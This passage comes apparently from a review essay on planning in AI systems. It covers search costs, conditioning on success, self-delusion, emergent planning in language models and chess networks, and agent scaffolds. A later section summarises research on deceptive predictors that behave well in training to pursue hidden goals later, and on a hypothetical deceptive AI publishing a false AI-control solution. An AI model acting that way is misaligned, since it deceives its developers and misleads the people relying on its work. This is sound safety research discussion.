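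Both of these results show that a competent system must have a model, but neither is a reason to think that a system with an excellent model is already competent at pursuing goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can be used to work out good policies for any well-defined goal, with no further experience. But working them out takes search, as it does in Go, and search can require a great deal of computation.

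### The cost of long plans

With five possible actions per step, there are about 10 million plans of 10 steps and 95 trillion plans of 20 steps. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need about three years to check every 20-step plan and 30 million years to check every 30-step plan.

Sampling avoids checking every plan, but its success depends on how common good plans are. If one random plan in 1,000 reaches the goal, a sample of 9,000 will almost certainly include one that does. If only one in a billion does, the chance is about 1 in 110,000. Planners such as the one for DINO-WM improve on this by drawing new plans near the best earlier ones, which helps when plans that come closer to succeeding score better. For example, a plan that stops a robot just short of a door can score better than one that leaves it across the room. But a burglar guessing a safe's ten-digit combination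 can't tell when nine digits are right, so even a perfect model of how the lock works would not reduce the number of guesses needed unless it also contained the combination.

Agrawal and colleagues tried to make the search itself cheaper. A neural network allows a computer to calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted outcome, so a planner can improve one plan step by step and does not have to test hundreds. In a maze task, however, this method exploited the model's errors badly. The predicted distance to the goal fell while the real distance did not, whereas the sampling planner showed almost no such gap. (Tian and colleagues also found no lost solutions when they paired that planner with the same model and a maze task of the same name.)

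One attempted fix was to run the faulty plans in a simulator and train the model on the results, but this did not improve planning. Training the model on slightly altered states and actions, chosen to make its predictions as inaccurate as possible, worked much better. The planner that uses less compute then matched or beat sampling across a range of tasks, in about a tenth of the time.

Replanning after every few actions limits how far errors build up but does not remove them. On Cube, the sampling planner succeeded 70% of the time with replanning, and 81% when Tian and colleagues added their check. Replanning also works only if the early actions leave room for correction, and an agent that has broken a machine or alerted a guard cannot go back and try its next-best plan.

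Learned shortcuts can reduce the amount of search much further. MuZero searches only a limited number of moves ahead because it can estimate who will win from there, and it skips most moves by predicting which ones are promising. Better candidate plans also reduce the search. If one in ten proposed plans works, a planner has a 98% chance of finding at least one that works among 36. A predictor trained on many records of people reaching their goals may be able to propose such plans itself.

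## Asking a predictor what a successful agent would do

A predictor trained on records of people pursuing goals can propose actions without searching through and scoring candidate plans. The user tells it that the goal was reached, asks what the person probably did, and then does the same. This method, called *conditioning on success*, only requires records that include outcomes.

By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor's answer is

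P(action | situation, success) = P(action | situation) × P(success | situation, action) / P(success | situation)

The predictor starts from what people usually do and gives more weight to actions that often preceded success. Suppose half of drivers take the motorway, where 90% arrive on time, and half take a back road, where 30% do. Of the drivers who arrive on time, 75% took the motorway. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, someone who picks the motorway with that probability will be on time 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the average driver.

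Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) popularized the method in *Decision Transformer*. They took the kind of network used for language models and trained it on records that listed, for each step, the reward still to come, the situation and the action. To make the network act, they entered a high future reward, let it predict the action, subtracted the reward it earned from that target and repeated the process. When trained only on random walks through a small set of connected points, it could produce shortest paths. On simulated walking and hopping robots, it averaged 74.7, where 100 is expert performance, compared with 63.9 for the best established method they tested and 46.4 for copying the records without asking for a high reward. Developers of language models use a similar method when they train a model to imitate its own successful answers.

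The theory behind the method is called *control as inference*, which Levine (2018) reviews in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. The theory gives each step a yes-or-no variable, "optimal", which is true with probability exp(r), where the reward r is zero or negative. Given that every step was optimal, the probability of a sequence of events is proportional to its ordinary probability times exp(total reward). If each action has only one possible outcome, the most probable sequence is the one with the highest total reward, so finding it amounts to planning. If outcomes depend partly on chance, the calculation also overestimates the probability of lucky events.

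Conditioning on success can go wrong even if the predictor is exactly right about the people in its records. A larger model or more records of the same kind would not fix these failures.

### Self-delusion

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical expert trader who has private information about whether a share will rise or fall. The expert buys before every rise and sells before every fall, and so always makes a profit. A predictor learns from records of the trades and profits, which don't include the private information. If rises and falls are equally common, the predictor correctly predicts that the expert will buy half the time, and that the expert will profit whether they buy or sell.

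If somebody lets the predictor trade, it buys or sells at random and makes a profit half the time, but it predicts a profit every time:

P(profit | buy) = 100%

P(profit | do(buy)) = 50%

The expert's private information is a confounder. It makes the expert's purchase evidence that the share will rise, but a purchase determined by the predictor's own output is no such evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *self-delusion* for the mistake of treating one's own action as evidence in this way. The paper shows that a system can avoid this mistake by treating its own past actions as interventions and only what it observes as evidence.

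Self-delusion can grow with every step. In one of Ortega and colleagues' examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A predictor then imitates the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine is best. If it treats its own choices as an expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen machine, rather than any other given machine, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing divides those odds by only 3, so the predictor still becomes more confident in the machine. In two of the three printed runs, it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

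Language models can make the same mistake. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". It then treats the guess as a fact and builds on it, because in the text it learned from, people who named an author usually knew the name.

The mistake matters little if the system can observe the facts the expert relied on. For cases where it can't, Ortega and colleagues propose having an expert show what they would have done in each situation the system gets itself into. Recordings of the expert are not enough, because they only cover situations that the expert's own actions led to.

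### A game of three cards

Douglas and colleagues found a related failure that involves no hidden information. In their game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability 1/2, whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose every card at random. They play three diamonds in 1/8 of games and win all of these. They start with a heart in half of games and win half of those, which is another 2/8. So players win 3/8 of all games, and only a third of the winners started with a diamond. When asked what a winner would play first, the predictor gives a diamond a probability of 1/3 and a heart 2/3.

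A random player who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, so the predictor is right about the players it learned from, but it is wrong about its own play. After a first diamond, every winner in the records played two more, so the conditioned predictor would too, and it would win every time. Yet it chooses the first card as if a less capable player were going to choose the rest, which Douglas and colleagues call *predictor-policy incoherence*. Always taking the predictor's most probable answer lowers the win rate further, because the player then always starts with a heart and wins half the time, compared with 2/3 for a player who picks cards at random according to the predictor's probabilities.

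The problem gets worse as plans get longer. If winning with diamonds required 20 in a row, the odds of the first card being a diamond would be 1 to 262,144. A predictor that has learned mostly from mediocre players therefore avoids plans that pay off only if every later step goes well, even if it could carry them out.

### Retraining on the predictor's own games

Both failures come from a mismatch between the people in the records and the system that now acts. Developers can remove it by letting the conditioned predictor play, recording the results, training it on those games, and conditioning on success again.

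In the card game, let p be the probability that the current player starts with a diamond. This player always follows a first diamond with two more, so a share p of all games are won with diamonds and a share (1 − p)/2 with hearts. Among winners, the odds of a first diamond are therefore

p : (1 − p)/2, or 2 × p/(1 − p)

These are twice the odds before retraining. The player's overall success rate is p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

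| Player | First card is a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on success | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

After ten rounds of retraining, the player wins 99.9% of games.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any finite game that ends in success or failure after a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes that the original players sometimes tried every action in every situation. For the last choice in a game, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to its original probability times its chance of success to the power k, so the best action is eventually chosen almost every time. Once the last choice has settled, the same reasoning applies to the one before it. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global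 Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a method that weights actions by the size of the reward.

Retraining on the records of its own trades also removes the trader's delusion. Only half of those purchases made a profit, so the retrained predictor gives a purchase a 50% chance of success. It still can't predict which shares will rise, because retraining doesn't give it the expert's private information.

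An experiment with a simulated 15-switch padlock shows the same difference. Ten of the code's settings are the same in every game, and the other five vary. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on experts who always knew the whole code, so it learned to predict that the lock would open even when it was guessing. Retraining the network on its own attempts, with the failures marked, reduced the gap between its predictions and the lock's real behaviour from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure. But the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

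Douglas and colleagues also trained a network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against an opponent who moved at random. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, it averaged 0.71 when it moved first. Retraining on 10,000 of its own games raised this average to 0.82, and a second round raised it to 0.83. A perfect player would beat a random opponent nearly every time, so the network was still far from perfect play after two rounds.

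The feedback must come from the world. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on its own unchecked text only confirms its delusions.

### Slow progress and missing actions

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning never lowers the chance of success, though it may barely raise it. For a single choice, the relative gain is

(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / average success rate)²

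where both are taken over the actions as the original players chose them. In Russo's example, players choose equally often between an option that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. Conditioning raises their success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the way to the best possible result. At that rate, it would take 230 rounds for the odds of choosing the better option to reach 99 to 1.

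Russo lists the long-run behaviour of repeated conditioning as an open question and warns that progress could stall, because nothing forces the system to try new actions. The convergence proof is consistent with this warning because it assumes exact probabilities, in which no action ever disappears. Real records are finite, so an action can disappear from them by chance. If random card players play ten games, there is a 26% chance that none of the games has three diamonds. If none does, a predictor that exactly copied the winners would never start with a diamond, and retraining would not change that.

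Longer tasks need far more records. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a deterministic task of H steps in which the method needs about 10^(H/2) records to learn the right first move, which is ten billion records for 20 steps. The paper also shows that the method generally can't join the good start of one record to the good end of another. A planner that works out consequences one step at a time can do this if it has seen the individual steps. Search over a world model can therefore find plans that nobody in the records carried out, while conditioning on success depends much more on somebody having carried out the whole plan.

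### Successes that came from luck

People succeed through both good choices and good luck, and a predictor can copy only the choices. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one option always returns 1. Another option, a gamble, returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. If players choose at random, a third of those who end up with 1 took the gamble. A predictor asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however many records it learns from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists this problem among the method's fundamental limitations.

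Paster and colleagues found the same problem in a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. When asked to win, a Decision Transformer did so in at most 57% of games. Increasing the training data from 250,000 steps to 5 million did not help.

Retraining can fix the gambling example. As it is repeated, the odds of the safe option among games that return 1 rise from 2 to 1, to 4 to 1, to 8 to 1. But retraining doesn't help when the target is badly chosen. In a version of an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one option always pays 0.9, and the other pays 1 with 10% probability and otherwise nothing. A predictor asked for a return of 1 never chooses the safe option, so it averages 0.1. Retraining never brings the safe option back, because a game that pays 0.9 never counts as a success.

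Russo solves this by counting each result as a success with a probability equal to its return. A game with a return of 0.9 then counts as a success 90% of the time. If players originally chose each option equally often, the odds of the safe option become 9 to 1, and one round of retraining raises them to 81 to 1.

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that people who use these systems generally set the target above the highest return that is theoretically possible, and that targets that are much too high or too low worsen results. A fairly ambitious target can help. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. One reliably returned about 0.9, while the other 99 averaged 0.5 and often returned close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold for success made the reliable option stand out, but a very high one favoured the volatile options.

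Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a guarantee that shows how ambition and chance interact. If each step has a surprising result with probability at most ε, and a share α of the records reach the target, then with a suitable target the predictor's average return falls short of the best possible by at most

ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

For a task of 10 steps with at most 1 point per step and ε = 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.13 points if a tenth of the records reach the target. If only one in 1,000 records does, the limit is about 10 points, the maximum possible score, so it guarantees nothing.

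Paster and colleagues offer another solution, which needs no new games. They prove that a predictor can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a player reached it gives no extra information about chance events along the way. They therefore group the game records by what players did, not by how lucky they were, and ask the predictor what a player in a group with a high average return would do. This raised the success rate in the game 2048 to 81%. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) gave a counterexample to the first version of their proof, and they corrected the proof by having the predictor use the whole history of the game.

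### Retraining one predictor on many goals

Some developers train a single predictor to pursue many goals, and count every game as a success at whatever it achieved. This lets the predictor learn from failed attempts, but it can undo the benefits of retraining. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two goals and two actions, in which each action leads to its own goal 60% of the time and to the other goal 40%.

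Suppose users ask for the two goals equally often. Among games that reach the first goal, 60% used the right action, so the retrained predictor chooses that action 60% of the time, and further rounds don't change this. It reaches the requested goal in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of games. Always choosing the right action would succeed in 60%, but even a predictor that starts out doing this falls to 52% after one round, because the training counts accidental successes as much as deliberate ones. If developers kept only the games that reached the goal the user had asked for, the odds of choosing the right action would grow by half with each round.

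When chance plays no part, no success is accidental. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that training on many goals in this way leads to optimal behaviour in that case. Under certain conditions, the behaviour is also close to optimal when chance plays only a small part.

### Leaving the failures in place

Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could use these failures for safety by designing training data so that a model simulates powerful agents that are mistaken about what they control or about which long plans they could carry out.

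A user may be able to get around incoherence without retraining by describing a more capable person. Suppose 1% of the card players are experts who always play three diamonds, and the rest choose at random. If the user asks what a winner would play first, the probability of a diamond is only 35%, because most winners are still random players. If the records label the experts, asking what an expert would play first raises the probability to 100%. Even without labels, a player who has won ten games in a row is an expert with a probability of over 99%, so asking what that player would do next works almost as well.

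Self-delusion is harder to fix by rewording the question, because the records don't include what the expert knew. But anyone who can run the system, record what happens and retrain it can remove both failures. The failures therefore offer some protection only as long as the system's operators don't train it on the results of its own actions.

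## Planning that arises inside systems trained to predict

Much of a predictor's training data comes from people who planned. Suppose a system has to predict White's 30th move in a game between chess grandmasters, given the moves before it. White chose that move by working out what would follow from several candidates. It is hard to see how a system could reliably predict such moves, in positions nobody has reached before, without working out some of the same consequences.

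Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to text in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a report on how to use powerful predictors safely. They doubt that a language model with human-level abilities could be just a loose collection of rules of thumb, because predicting people should take some optimisation. If so, training a predictor only for accuracy could give it the search ability that a planner otherwise gets from outside code.

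The argument has several weak points. A predictor may find shortcuts that make planning unnecessary. If it does plan, it may plan only as well as the people it learned from. And a system can work out what someone else would do without trying to make it happen.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a language model plans only if its internal representation of a word causes it to write that word later (forward planning) and also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). Finding traces of a future word inside a model does not prove that it plans. They point out that a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has easily predictable outputs but plans nothing.

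In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, its second line ended with "starving rabbit". The researchers had split the model's internal activity into features, most of which respond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end with "a powerful habit" instead, as *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases the next line ended with the inserted word, and the model wrote a different line to reach it. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

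Smaller models plan less. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and did worse when they switched off its features for the planned word.

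On couplets, the same 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it seldom planned a whole line. It usually began the second line without a target and looked back for the rhyme near the end. When the researchers replaced the rhyming sound stored at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. The models therefore showed forward planning but little backward planning, except that some features seemed to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", a few words ahead.

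Researchers disagree about how common this planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, while *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break only as models get larger. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for planning in small open models and did not find it. Across 8,640 lines, changes made at the line break never altered the rhyme, although the same changes did when made just before the rhyming word. The paper does not claim to refute the original finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it estimates that Haiku is at least a hundred times larger than the models it tested.

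Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training on text may only weakly encourage planning. During training, a language model predicts each word given the correct previous words. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A model that trains on its own output does, so it may face more pressure to plan. This matters for interpreting the rhyme studies because Claude 3.5 Haiku and the main Qwen-3 models had further training after learning to predict text.

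### Looking ahead in chess

Chess engines can calculate the best continuation in a given position, so researchers know which future moves to look for inside a network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such moves in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with a tree search, but the researchers used the network alone. It processes a position once and gives each move a probability, and it still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

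The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a smaller version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity for a single square with the activity from the altered position.

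Across the puzzles, copying the activity for the square of the player's second move reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for whichever unrelated square had the most influence was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. One link in the network often carried information from the square of the later move to that of the earlier one. Cutting this link, by setting one number out of about 1.5 million to zero, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the player's second move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

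*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the effect as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal at that distance was weak. The network also evaluated alternatives. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one winning sequence, the network often switched to another. The influence of later moves varied greatly with the type of position. Both studies used puzzles that reward calculation, so they do not show that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

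Leela is an imperfect test of what prediction alone produces, because it learned from self-play rather than human games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that a tree search, guided by a Leela network, chose every move in these games. The network then learned to predict how much of the search went to each move. In that sense it predicts a planner, and it did learn to look ahead. But a better network also makes the search stronger, which gives the next network a better planner to predict. People's writing does not improve in this way each time a language model learns from it.

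Maia, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating, is closer to a pure predictor. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined how Maia handles knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. As the rating rose, the computation that mattered most moved to later layers, which can build on the results of earlier ones. This fits the idea that predicting better players takes more computation, but it isn't evidence of look-ahead. As Jenner and colleagues note, a network can recognise a fork from the pattern of pieces.

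### Can a predictor outplay the people it learned from?

A system that perfectly predicted club players' moves would play like a club player. Hubinger and colleagues see the same limit in language models. Even if a model could do a task better than anyone alive, a user who asks it what people would write today will get work only as good as what people produce today.

A predictor can become much more skilled if it learns from a stronger planner. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that plays chess at close to grandmaster level without search. The network learned to approximate, in a single step, the judgements of a conventional engine that had done the searching in advance. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) therefore describes the work as distilling a search algorithm into a network. The experiment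 shows that a predictor can absorb much of a planner's skill, but not that it could reach the same level from human games.

A predictor can still improve somewhat on its sources by leaving out their mistakes. Suppose 60% of players find the best move in a position and the rest make different errors. A predictor that picks moves in proportion to their probabilities will also go wrong 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most probable move will always find the best one. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this effect in networks trained on chess games, and some of the networks played better than any player in their training data. The method fails where most players make the same mistake, and it can't find a move that hardly anyone plays. It can even make play worse, as it did in the three-card game, where most winners had started with the worse card.

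### Wrong turns in Manhattan

A system may also predict well without an accurate picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride listed an origin, a destination and a series of turns, and the network had to predict the next turn. The best network, trained on rides that wandered at random, proposed legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets, and the routes got much worse when the researchers forced detours.

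The map inside that network is much better than the one the researchers reconstructed. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's internal activity and could identify 99.6% of the intersections they tested with at least 90% accuracy. They could also "teleport" the taxi by editing its position inside the network. For 94% of intersections, when they moved the taxi there and the destination was one turn away, the network chose the turn that would finish the ride in more than half of the trials. This shows that the network was using the map.

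The model's errors came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position. The representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and on long rides the signal for the right one can become so weak that the signal for a wrong one dominates. The test rides typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on rides with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%.

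The rides in the training data strongly affected what the network learned. Beckmann and colleagues compared this network with one of the same size trained on efficient routes with some random variation.

| Training rides | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Rides completed despite forced detours |
|---|---|---|
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Near-shortest routes | 17.1% | 0.2% |

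The network trained on near-shortest routes had a poorer map than the one trained on random rides, and it could hardly ever recover from a detour. The argument that predicting planners requires planning would suggest the opposite, because near-shortest routes are closer to what a competent driver would produce. The network had still learned the rough direction of the destination, which may be enough to predict most turns on an efficient route. Random rides also visit many places that no sensible driver would, much as experiments produce combinations that never occur in ordinary records.

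Beckmann and colleagues found a single internal setting that controlled how directly the network trained on wandering rides headed for its destination. Turning it up was a small edit, but it changed the network's behaviour from random wandering to something close to the shortest path. The network had never needed to take the shortest path in training, but it had learned most of what it needed to do so.

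### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on planetary motion. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using a small sample of correct answers. This should have been easy if the network had been using Newton's law, but its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five sets of solar systems. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance.

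*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the trouble to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol. The network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it did so poorly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. When they gave it only the most recent positions, it represented gravitational forces instead.

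An ellipse and a force law both predict the path of an undisturbed planet. But a spacecraft that fires its engines leaves its ellipse, and predicting its new path requires the force law. Training a network for accuracy on undisturbed orbits does not favor the force law over the ellipse. In this case, a small change in the information available to the network determined which of the two it learned.

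A network may also keep only the details that affect its next prediction. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the board game Othello and then had them reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. Such a board is enough to predict a legal next move, but planning several moves ahead would require the missing details.

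### Scores on formal planning tests

For several years, language models did badly at producing complete plans. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University was prominent among those who argued that the models could not plan. Early models could not reliably solve even simple puzzles about stacking blocks, and they failed almost completely when researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones.

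That result no longer holds for newer models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and controlling lifts. Each problem stated the starting situation, the goal and the effects of every possible action. Some involved hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers compared the models with conventional planning software, which had 30 minutes per problem.

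| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with meaningless names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Familiarity may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro on four of the eight kinds of problem, which it often recognised despite the meaningless names. On the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with normal names, so it did not depend much on familiar words.

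All of these models had training beyond prediction. Even GPT-3.5 was trained further to follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 mostly to training on problems that require reasoning, which the next section covers. The scores therefore show what developers can build on top of a predictor, and cannot be credited to prediction alone.

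The strong models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of about 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on one problem. So much of its planning happens in text it can reread and correct, whereas Leela's network chooses a move in a single pass. Gemini also relies on known methods. For block puzzles, it often unstacks everything onto the table and builds the required towers from scratch, which avoids most of the search.

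These problems test only the ability to find good actions, one of the three requirements for dangerous action, because the researchers supplied the goal and the effects of each action. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse at repairing the simulated greenhouses, where it had to discover the effects itself.

### Predicting a plan without pursuing it

A system that can work out a winning attack does not necessarily try to win. When a user asks Maia to imitate a weak player, it predicts the weak player's blunders, and a more accurate version would predict them better. Hubinger and colleagues hope that powerful predictors will continue to only predict. They fear a system that has some other goal and predicts well during training only because good predictions help it achieve that goal later. Its outputs in training would look the same as an honest predictor's, so measuring accuracy could not distinguish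 the two.

They argue that training is more likely to produce the honest system when the intended objective is simple. Both systems need a detailed model of the world, but the honest one must also contain the intended objective, while the deceptive one can contain any simple goal and work out from its world model how to behave in training. If developers want a system to satisfy human preferences, the honest version has to specify those preferences, or at least where to find them in its world model, and this may take a lot of information. If developers want a system to predict, almost all the complexity is already in the world model and the instruction to give accurate probabilities adds very little, so a deceptive system has little or no advantage in simplicity. A system would also have to know that it is an AI in training to deceive its developers, and predicting text gives it less reason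 to work this out than many other tasks do.

Hubinger and colleagues qualify both points. A predictor must also represent how events in the world become training data, including in cases not covered by its training, and a deceptive system might not need to store a fixed answer to this. Information about its own situation would eventually help a predictor too, for instance when predicting text about AI companies. They conclude only that prediction is the easiest objective they know of to instil faithfully. This is a theoretical argument about which systems training tends to produce, and it depends on assumptions about simplicity, which nobody has measured in large models.

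Even a completely honest predictor can produce harmful plans, because it may be predicting what a harmful author would write. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would most likely have been outstanding humans, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been computers. Similarly, the better the work a user requests, the more likely the predictor is to predict what an AI would write.

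Suppose a user asks for a complete solution, published next year, to the problem of keeping powerful AI under control. The predictor gives a 1% chance that a powerful and deceptive AI will exist by then. Such an AI would publish a convincing but false solution half the time, in order to mislead people. Otherwise, the chance that human researchers publish a convincing solution is 0.5%. The two explanations then have probabilities of

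deceptive AI: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

human researchers: 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495

If a solution appears, there is about a 50% chance that the deceptive AI wrote it. About half the time, then, the predictor would show the user its best guess at a deceptive text while doing exactly what its developers wanted. It could do this without having seen a text by such an AI or being as capable as one. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malicious superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should trust.

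Asking about the present is still dangerous, because a complete solution appearing today would be so surprising that a hidden AI might again be the most likely explanation. The risk also grows as AI systems write more of the internet, since any given text is then more likely to come from one. Hubinger and colleagues found an early sign of this in a version of GPT-3.5, which wrote a short article about the future of AI. The article ended by stating that an AI writer had produced it, although further training may have made the model more likely to describe itself this way.

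Their main remedy is to ask for work that people could plausibly have done, and to describe the circumstances in enough detail that a human is still the most likely author. This keeps the predictor's output close to what people can already achieve. If a user asks for much more than that, the predicted author is increasingly likely to be an AI, and the predictor will reproduce that AI's aims along with its skill.

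## From predictor to agent: further training, scaffolds and the gap that remains

A language model that has only learned to predict text can write out a harmful plan, but the plan has no effect until somebody carries it out. To turn such a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that gives the model a goal, performs the actions it writes down and feeds back the results. They also train the model further on whether its actions succeed, which makes it better at finding actions that work.

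### A loop around the model

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe a simple scaffold for answering trivia questions in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*:

1. The code gives the model a question and explains how to use a search tool.
2. The model writes down a thought, followed by either a search or an answer.
3. If the model wrote a search, the code runs it and adds the paragraph it finds to the text.
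4. The model continues from the longer text, for up to five rounds.

In every round the model continues a text, as it learned to do in training. But the text now contains the results of its earlier outputs, and some tasks are impossible without them. For example, an agent that doesn't know who directed a film must look up the director's name before it can search for their nationality. If the scaffold allows only one search per attempt, more attempts don't help.

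Small changes to the loop can matter a lot. For example, GPT-6 Astra repaired more of the simulated greenhouses when it could see the full history of its experiments.

### Training on outcomes

The second step is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or software that has to pass tests. The model attempts each task several times, often eight. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. This resembles the retraining that turned a random card player into a reliable winner, except that the model also learns from its failures.

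Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. To find out, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after it using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

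Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at one while it stops finding the solution to the other:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks four times as good on one attempt, but the original model can solve more problems if it has enough attempts.

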